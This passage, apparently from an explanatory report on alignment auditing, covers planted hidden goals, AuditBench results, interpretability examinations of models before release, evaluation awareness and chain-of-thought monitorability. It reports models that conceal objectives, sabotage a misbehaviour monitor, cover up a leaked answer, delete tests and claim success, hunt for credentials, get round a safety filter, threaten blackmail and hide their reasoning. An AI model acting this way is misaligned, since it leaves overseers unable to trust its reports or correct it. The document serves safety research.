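Asking the model about its objective rarely works once it has learned to conceal it. In the replication, an automated questioner almost never got the model to reveal the objective, even when the questioner was told what it was and could write the opening words of the model's replies.

Marks and colleagues had more success when they took the model out of its usual role by having it write the user's next message or continue a third-person text about "the assistant". In the original model, 1.2% of the user messages and 11.4% of the third-person continuations revealed something about the reward models' biases. Even the lower rate is useful because an auditor can easily draw many samples. If each has a 1.2% chance of revealing something, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is about 70%. But neither method worked on the replicated model after its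 concealment training, which suggests that small differences in training can determine whether a method works.

Searching the training data was the simplest approach. The model had learned its objective from documents that described it, so an auditor who found them could read about the objective. Searching the data would not help much with a goal that arose by accident, since nobody would have written it down.

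### AI agents as auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time, so researchers can repeat the same audit and see which tools help. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave an agent the original game, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its features. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and combining many agents' findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and searching the training data were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so they warn that these results may be unrepresentative.

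A single game also provides little evidence about other secrets. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents, then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. They report that models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time before this training and about 2% of the time after the stronger version.

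The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
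| Choosing the start of the model's replies, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Adding a pattern of activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Methods that used only inputs and outputs therefore performed best. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text, the agent never tried this.

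The five tools that used the models' internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools slightly lowered its performance. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although the agent did not get their raw output. A program first ran the target model on 50 general questions, kept the most active features, and removed those that concerned only grammar or did not fit a common theme.

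Interpretability tools did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With a list of active features, several of which concerned AI governance, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight. But when the agent, with help, chose the start of the model's replies, it succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No interpretability tool helped the agent discover this. When the agent had the model write the users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

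The agent can also fail to use good evidence that a tool provides. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming tasks, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Agents may fail this way less often as they improve, so *AuditBench* is better evidence about what current agents can do with interpretability than about what the models' internals could reveal.

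Newer tools may also do better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, which an agent can read more easily than a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with this tool beat the baselines on an audit of an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

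### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden goal, and that an audit raises a false alarm on 5% of the models that don't. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal and 900 do not. If the audit catches 90% of hidden goals, it passes 10 of the 100 and 855 of the 900. The chance that a model has a hidden goal after passing is then 10/865, or about 1.2%. If the audit catches only half, it passes 50 of the 100, and the chance is 50/905, or about 5.5%. In general,

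$$P(\text{hidden goal} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-a)},$$

where $p$ is the chance before the audit, $d$ is the share of hidden goals the audit catches and $a$ is its false-alarm rate. If $d$ is no higher than $a$, a pass provides no reassurance at all.

Suppose the models that passed the weaker audit go through a second one that also catches half of hidden goals and has the same false-alarm rate. If its mistakes are independent of the first audit's, it passes 25 of the 50 remaining models with a hidden goal and about 812 of the 855 without one, and the chance that a passing model has a hidden goal falls from 5.5% to about 3%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first audit, all 905 models pass again and the chance stays at 5.5%.

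The best argument for using interpretability, even if it catches fewer hidden goals than prompting does, is that it might catch different ones. A model that recognises a test could behave well in any number of conversations, but that recognition might still show up in its activity. *AuditBench* found that tools can have different blind spots. On four models that habitually agreed with mistaken users, the agent found the habit in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's records, compared with 17 using chat alone. On the four models with a concern for animal welfare, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 runs with the records, compared with 60 using chat alone. However, both methods rely on conversations. An auditor would most like to see a class of hidden goals that interpretability finds and good prompting misses, but the sceptic of AI regulation did not provide an example.

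If *AuditBench*'s success rates applied to real models, passing an audit with the best tool, which succeeded 58% of the time, would lower the chance that a model has a hidden objective from 10% to about 4.7%. The average success rate was only 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training. At that rate, a pass would lower the chance only to about 8.3%. These figures are rough because every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour and the agent is told to guess, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

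Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include innocent models. They gave a human auditor five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. In one, a saboteur had to fix a crashing program that monitored AI systems for misbehaviour. The model made the program's checks for deception and self-preservation return nothing, then reported that it had simplified the program to save memory.

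The auditor sorted all five models correctly within two hours. He was over 97% confident about each saboteur and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment", though he could not rule out sabotage by the other two models. The agent itself singled out only one of the three saboteurs in its report. It had found incriminating conversations with the other two saboteurs, but lost them when it summarised thousands of others. The auditor's success is encouraging, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

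False alarms also affect whether anyone acts. In the example above, an audit that catches half of hidden goals raises 50 true alarms and 45 false ones, so a company that would lose a lot of money by withholding its model could easily persuade itself that an alarm was false. A model that passes may also still have a hidden goal, and this risk grows with the number of models released. If a developer releases 20 models, each with a 1.2% chance of a hidden goal, the chance that at least one has such a goal is about 21%, assuming the chances are independent.

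### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

All these success rates were measured on secrets that researchers planted. A goal that arises in ordinary training might look quite different inside a model, and then the rates would not apply to it.

Planted goals are probably easier to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* acknowledges that the narrow training used to plant a goal changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activity, whereas a natural goal might be more diffuse. A planted goal also often comes with a ready-made description. The model in the original game had read about its objective, so it had an explicit concept for an autoencoder to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which discusses models that deliberately underperform, notes that real sandbagging models might not represent themselves as underperforming deliberately.

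The best evidence for this worry comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For instance, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although it could return numbers larger than "max". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. An AI agent then had to predict which changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Neither sparse autoencoders nor two newer tools that describe a model's activity in words improved its predictions, although all three kinds of tool had helped in games with planted secrets. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one led to the other.

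This should make people cautious about success in auditing games, but it does not show that interpretability would miss a natural hidden goal. Predicting the effect of renaming two inputs is a different task from noticing that a model is concealing an objective. Also, the agent could only read the model's activity, not change it, so it could not run the experiments that researchers normally use to establish causes.

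There is also evidence that planting can make interpretability look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a model to have a secret often damages its general abilities. They examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. In the models that had kept more of their general knowledge, one simple interpretability tool revealed more about the quirk (the correlation was 0.76). They recommend mixing the trained model's parameters with those of the original:

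$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}.$$

A lower $q$ keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the planted behaviour. A tool's score on models with planted behaviour could therefore overstate or understate how well it works on real models, so researchers can't correct the error just by lowering the score.

Defenders of planted goals can also point out that the goal in the original game was realistic, since real models do exploit flaws in their reward models. More importantly, researchers can't calculate how many hidden goals an audit misses unless they know which models have one. A compromise is to let misalignment arise in a way that could plausibly happen by accident. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if a test model acquires its flaw in roughly the way a real model would, its internal representations should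 roughly resemble a real model's. The researchers tried this with a model that became misaligned after learning to exploit its reward. Auditing such a model would be closer to the real problem, but it would be harder to tell whether the auditors had succeeded, because no researcher would have chosen the goal and recorded it beforehand.

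## Anthropic's examinations of model internals before release

Auditors of a new commercial model have no planted goal to check their findings against. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic has nevertheless examined the internals of new models before release. It describes its findings in system cards, the long documents it publishes about its models. Some of the most detailed findings are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company began using internally in February 2026.

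The researchers mainly used sparse autoencoders, which gave them lists of active features, and an activation verbalizer, a copy of the model that Anthropic had trained to describe internal activity in sentences. Most of the examples come from early versions of Mythos Preview, which behaved worse than the final version.

### A cheated answer made to look plausible

In one session, an early version of the model had to estimate a number and give a confidence interval, a range showing how uncertain the estimate is. It was told not to read the database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that number without disclosing the leak, and widened the interval so that it would look, in its reasoning's words, "tight but not implausibly tight".

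The interval was in effect a false explanation, because it implied that the model had estimated a number it had actually looked up. It also fits the definition of a deceptive explanation, because the model's reasoning shows that it had the exact figure.

The researchers found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active while the model chose the interval. When it reasoned that it had seen the answer unintentionally, features related to rationalising theft and to "just following orders" were active. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model regarded its excuse as somewhat disingenuous, but two feature labels are limited evidence for that conclusion.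 The excuse was true of the search, though it did not justify submitting the result.

Anyone who read the model's reasoning would already have caught the cover-up, so the internal evidence mainly helped separate the accident from the concealment that followed. The researchers report no experiment in this case showing that the features influenced what the model did. The card's introduction describes what seems to be the same episode differently. In that version, the model tried to solve the problem independently and made sure that its answer was not too accurate.

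An episode from training is better evidence that examining internals can reveal something the text leaves out. The model had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts, but it used macros and defined an unused variable at the top of its script whose name falsely indicated that it had used none. Nothing it wrote mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer's output described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anthropic did not test whether this apparent reasoning about a grader affected the model's output.

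The two tools can also give different results. In another training episode, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about 10% of the points examined, while the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. This may be right, but the model had been told in its instructions that passing the tests would earn most of its reward, so the verbalizer may have been picking up those instructions rather than any deliberation about them.

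### Strengthening and weakening a feature

The researchers tested whether a feature mattered in a session where a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the fix with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the necessary credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials in places it was not supposed to look, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe or risky code was active intermittently and peaked when the model suggested reading that memory.

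When the researchers weakened this feature and reran the session, the model searched less and mostly tried to do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other sessions, a moderate increase produced more misbehaviour and a larger one produced less. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the forbidden action and its badness, so a small increase makes the action more salient and a large one triggers a refusal.

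This is much stronger evidence than a list of active features, because it shows that the feature affects behaviour. It also means the feature is less useful as an alarm, because an overseer who sees it become active cannot tell from that alone whether the model is about to break a rule or refuse.

The researchers also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked the model to delete. They cut real sessions off just before the destructive step and had the model continue each one many times. Adding activity patterns for peacefulness or relaxation made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, so someone choosing warning signs by their labels would probably have chosen the wrong ones.

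Labels also leave it unclear what it means to call a model "aware" of its wrongdoing. Anthropic's summary of the cover-ups concludes that the early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, but its detailed account of one cover-up is more cautious. A safety filter had blocked a risky permission setting, and the model wrote a workaround. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model represented getting round a check without representing this as wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic again reported such awareness, this time that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. How worrying this is depends considerably on whether the model represented a rule or represented breaking the rule as wrong.

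### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

The most important use of these tools may be to check other tests. In one Anthropic test, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market. When a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium, the model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, as if the request were real. But the verbalizer described the conversation as a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

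Anthropic calls this unverbalized evaluation awareness, meaning that a model's internal activity indicates that it recognises a test, but nothing it writes does. After removing conversations in which the scenario itself mentioned testing, the researchers found signs of unspoken awareness in about 29% of the remaining test conversations. When they counted individual replies instead, they found signs of awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In a comparison set of about 2,700 replies from real programming sessions at Anthropic, they found such signs in seven.

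Some of these figures may be too high or too low, because they depend on the verbalizer and on another model that judged its descriptions. A simpler probe for evaluation awareness agreed with them only weakly, but the contrast with ordinary use makes it unlikely that the verbalizer reports signs of this awareness regardless of context. Anthropic cautions that false signs could be more common in real high-stakes conversations.

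If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test underestimates how often it will misbehave in use. The rate that testers observe is

$$\text{observed rate} = (1-s)\,m + s\,m',$$

where $s$ is the share of test conversations in which the model suspects a test, $m$ is how often it misbehaves when it does not, and $m'$ is how often it misbehaves when it does. Suppose $m$ is 1% and $m'$ is zero. If $s$ is 29%, the observed rate is 0.71%, which is not far off. If $s$ is 95%, the observed rate is 0.05%, and 1,000 test conversations would probably contain no misbehaviour at all.

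Anthropic considers a rate of 29% low enough that, with its other evidence, it can understand the model reasonably comprehensively. But the average matters less than the rate in the most dangerous scenarios. The researchers found particularly high rates in tests of whether the model would resist being shut down, and in high-stakes settings where it had a great deal of autonomy. They saw no obvious difference between the model's scores on these scenarios and on others, which is mildly reassuring, though scores on different scenarios are hard to compare.

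A more direct check is to suppress the internal signs of evaluation awareness and repeat the test. When the researchers did this to an early version of Mythos Preview, misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and the model still behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 did without any interference. As a control, the researchers also changed the model's activity in ways unrelated to testing. These changes generally had smaller effects, or none that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

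Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a more worrying result from the same kind of experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model played an email assistant and learned that an executive who was planning to shut it down was having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in this scenario, although some earlier models had. But before it wrote anything, its internal activity contained patterns for "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

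This shows that "never" in the test results depended partly on the model recognising the test, but it does not establish how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in a real office. A model that cannot represent an obviously staged story as fictional is in an unnatural state, and may behave differently than it would if the situation were real. Good behaviour can also be sincere when the model recognises a test. A model that would refuse to buy uranium for anyone will also refuse when it suspects that the buyer is a researcher. But the refusal alone cannot distinguish this model from one that refuses only under observation.

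### Natural language autoencoders

The verbalizer is half of what Anthropic calls a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how to train one without knowing the right descriptions in advance. The verbalizer turns a piece of activity, $h$, into text. A second copy of the model, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to produce the original activity:

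$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{text} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h}.$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ as similar to $h$ as possible. This is like judging a description of a photograph by how well someone else can redraw the photograph from it. A vague description leads to a poor reconstruction, so the verbalizer has to learn to include what matters.

The reward depends on how accurate the reconstruction is, so a false description can score well if it leads to a good one. In one case, a description from the verbalizer included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The phrase might still help the reconstructor if the activity represented something similar, such as a person describing their clothes. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but they can't check for an invented motive, such as a wish to avoid detection, in the same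 way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

Some of the evidence that the descriptions are informative comes from predictions. When Opus 4.6 began a rhyming couplet, the descriptions indicated that it was planning to end with "rabbit". The descriptions also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

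In the strongest test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the auditing game with the model that exploits the biases of reward models. According to Anthropic, auditors with a natural language autoencoder but no training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools or none. At a 12% success rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 92% of the time, but someone would still have to identify the right answer. The researchers had also planted the model's goal, which may have made it easier to find.

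The amount of computation required is another obstacle to catching rare events. The verbalizer writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every piece of activity it describes. At 300 per description, describing all 10,000 points in a session would produce three million words or fragments. Anthropic considers this impractical for long sessions or for large-scale monitoring during training, so researchers have to decide where to look first. For Mythos Preview, they filtered training sessions using features, which take less computation. They flagged sessions in which a worrying feature was unusually active, had Claude sort them into groups, and read the most concerning groups themselves.

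### The J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that produces lists of single words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, whether or not it says that word in the current text. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives at its centre:

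$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's activity at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its activity in the last layer at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the first alters the second. Researchers multiply the activity they want to read by $J_\ell$, rescale the result, and put it through the model's final step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. The lens displays the highest-scoring words.

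Averaging over a thousand texts is essential because it is meant to separate what the activity stands for from how one text happens to use it. In a question about legs, for example, activity that stands for a spider may mainly raise the chance of "eight", but across many different texts it should more consistently raise the chance of "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of combinations of a few such patterns the J-space. They tested it mainly by swapping one pattern for another. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the J-space before Claude answers, though it is not in the question or the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.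 These are good tests of whether Claude uses the patterns, because editing a passive record of its reasoning would not change its answers.

The lens covers only part of what a model does, as Anthropic estimates that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the most active contents of the J-space were removed, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. This gives some hope that a complicated plan would have to pass through the J-space, though a harmful habit that needs no such reasoning might never appear there. Gurnee and colleagues add that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately, and that many important concepts have no single entry in the model's vocabulary.

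The lens can't produce a made-up explanation as a verbalizer can, but its users can read too much into a word. In a scenario from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that recorded the score. The lens displayed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic suggests that "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the fake data look plausible. The researchers knew what the model was doing when they read these words, which makes that interpretation natural but does little to test it.

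Because the lens looks for things a model is ready to say, training that stops a model from talking about a goal could also hide the goal from the lens. The evidence so far is encouraging. The lens displayed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. But Gurnee and colleagues also found that they could change the contents of the J-space by training the model on what it would say if interrupted and asked to reflect. They used this to improve the model's behavior, but it also means that a developer who trains a model to give reassuring reflections should be careful about treating a reassuring J-space as independent evidence.

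### What the findings changed

None of these findings appears to have stopped a release. Anthropic delayed wider internal use of Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so, but because of the model's capabilities rather than anything found in its internals. The review included roughly a dozen sets of checks, one of which was a behavioural audit with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed. It found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use went ahead.

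The review missed the most worrying behaviour, including the cover-ups, which emerged only when people used the model on long tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that it was unaware of this level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. The detailed explanations therefore came after the cover-ups had happened. This was in time for later versions of the model, but would have been too late for a task with irreversible consequences.

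Anthropic later decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, again because of its capabilities, in this case its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave a limited number of partners access for defensive work and urged them not to use the model where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse. The card containing this warning also described the model as the best-aligned Anthropic had released. Anthropic was still cautious because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong.

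The findings had more effect on training. The researchers sometimes fixed problems they had found by monitoring features, and the company adjusted its training several times in response to the reckless behaviour. It saw no clear cover-ups by the final version. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even with earlier versions its monitoring had found clear cases in fewer than one in a million programming sessions.

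The researchers never used feature activity directly as a training signal. This was sensible, because a model penalized whenever a "deception" feature is active could learn to deceive without activating it, which would make the monitoring useless.

Anthropic has an interest in the results, since it examines its own product and decides what to publish. Outsiders have checked some parts of the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which lists interpretability among its evidence. The review checked the report's argument but did not repeat the measurements. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, draws on the card's findings, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

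The J-space work has had closer scrutiny. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including the neuroscientists who developed the theory of consciousness that inspired it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that Anthropic was still revising its paper during their exchanges, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic has also released code for the lens and the autoencoders. All this helps outsiders test the methods, but they can't check what the company found inside Claude without the model's parameters. The most useful outside check would be to give independent researchers access to a model's internals before its release and let them publish whatever they found.

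Google DeepMind has released sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models, and OpenAI has used the technique to find features linked to misaligned behaviour. Neither company appears to include examinations of model internals in its release documents as regularly as Anthropic does. OpenAI has relied more on reading what its models write while they reason.

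## The written reasoning of OpenAI's models, up to GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought may reveal more than an explanation given afterwards, because the model may need the chain of thought to reach its answer. Developers also tend to reward explanations for pleasing people, but they can train a model to reason by rewarding only the final result.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a small comparison in which researchers asked several reasoning models follow-up questions after a task, such as whether they had used a hint. The models reasoned in writing before they replied. Giving a second model this new reasoning revealed more about what they had done than giving it only the replies. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

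### Why a model may need to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, starts from how language models are built. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers have worked out for the current token (a word or part of one) and earlier tokens, but a result from a high layer can get back to the lower layers only if the model writes a token and reads it in again.

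If a model has $L$ layers and writes $n$ tokens before its answer, the longest calculation it can do one step after another is therefore

$$\text{longest chain of steps} = L \times (n + 1),$$

counting one step per layer. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a plan takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The model can't work this out silently and has to write at least nine tokens first.

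Nine tokens would not tell a reader much. The argument proves that some of the working must pass through the text, but not that the text is complete or readable. Korbak and colleagues argue that it is readable because models learn to write from human language and so tend to use words in their ordinary senses. They conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks, and that people can understand it by default.

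This matters for existential risk because many of the worst actions, such as sabotaging research without anyone noticing, probably take a lot of planning. If so, a model would have to write out the reasoning that is most important to catch. That would be a better safeguard than a high average rate of honesty, because it would depend on how hard the task is.

But some dangerous actions take no planning. An agent that already controls part of a power grid might do great damage with one command. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning may contain only the innocent part of the model's thinking. For example, an agent choosing between suppliers might need the text to add up a hundred costs, but not to decide which inconvenient costs to leave out. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this kind, in which the model needed the text to reach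 its answer but monitoring still failed.

Models also tend to write out reasoning even when they don't need it. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Monitors can catch misbehaviour by reading this text, but Korbak and colleagues warn that innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety if the model could do the task without writing it out.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. If developers use much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, the text could drift away from readable English. Developers could also start rewarding the reasoning for its appearance, directly or by accident, or adopt architectures that can reason at length without writing. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure monitorability,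 publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a model becomes harder to monitor during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI measures monitorability by having a monitor, usually another model, make predictions about an agent's behaviour. Its December 2025 suite has 13 evaluations with 24 environments in total. "Intervention" tests extend the earlier planted-hint experiments, and the monitor has to detect whether the hint or other change influenced the answer. "Process" tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In "outcome-property" tests, the monitor predicts something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats.

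The score is the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = (\text{share of real cases flagged}) \times (\text{share of other cases cleared}).$$

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating programs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

Intervention tests need a correction because the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. The hint then accounts for about 60 of the 80, or 75%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a common correction, which divides the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags by this 75% and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags 60 of the 80 therefore receives the maximum score of 1.

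*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that this kind of score can improve without detection improving. In the example, 20 of the monitor's 60 flags could be on answers that the model would have given without the hint. The monitor would then have a perfect score despite missing a third of the answers that the hint caused.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI measures monitorability and not faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication might omit the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. Monitorability is a sensible standard for safety, since an overseer who can tell that a model's plan is harmful can do without most of the model's reasons. However, a good score covers only the properties that somebody thought to test.

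### Results before Astra

In almost every setting OpenAI studied in 2025, monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Over two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little, though OpenAI noted that much larger runs might still reduce it. But monitorability was very low on one test of whether models adjust their moral judgements to please a user.

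Model size also affected how easily the reasoning could be monitored. OpenAI trained a family of models with a hundredfold range in the computation used for their initial training, then gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning. A small model that reasoned at length could match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Larger models do more computation for each token, so they have more opportunity to work things out without writing them down. Choosing the smaller model takes more computation in total and may give slightly worse performance, a disadvantage OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them did not fit the trend well.

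A model's monitorability score can fall without the model becoming less open. In OpenAI's sandbagging test, monitorability seemed to drop late in one training run, but Guan and colleagues traced the drop to chance. They had run each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, so when the intervention did nothing, it still appeared to have a small effect about half the time. They now use some of the runs to decide whether a question counts and the others to score it. With this method, too few questions remained late in training to report any result.

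### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

A developer who can read a model's reasoning will be tempted to penalise the model during training for planning to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that this leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and leads models to hide their intent.

This is dangerous because it can hide cheating from the developer. Suppose a model cheats on 40 of 100 tasks and its reasoning shows the cheating every time. After the training, it cheats on 30 tasks but its reasoning shows the cheating on only five. A developer who relies on the reasoning would think cheating had fallen from 40 tasks to five, when it had fallen only to 30. The reasoning has become a strategic explanation, like the human simulator's reports about the vault.

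The obvious reply is to keep graders away from the reasoning and reward only results. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI has tried to follow this rule since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, adds that it hid that model's reasoning from users mainly to protect the text from pressure to make it presentable. (A lesser motive was to stop others from training their own models on it.)

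The rule has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that unsupervised reasoning may be unfit to show to users, and suggests that another model could summarise it or clean it up. Users would then get a second-hand account written for them, the kind of explanation that chains of thought were supposed to improve on. Outside evaluators depend on the company for access to the original reasoning. The developer also gives up a possible way to make models safer, since Korbak and colleagues find it plausible that some kinds of training on the reasoning itself would substantially improve alignment.

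The rule is also hard to keep. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers for looking good can affect the reasoning too. If developers repeatedly use a monitor to find cheating, fix the flaw that allowed it and train again, they may select for cheating that the monitor misses. According to Pachocki, another difficulty is that agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

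### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. The company says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write anything incriminating and better at controlling what it writes.

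OpenAI's models quickly became better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives success rates from 0.1% to 36.1% for the models in that study, most of them below 10%. Reinforcement learning had made those models worse at this, which was good for monitoring, but it made Astra better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. In one example, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating between capital and small letters throughout its reasoning.

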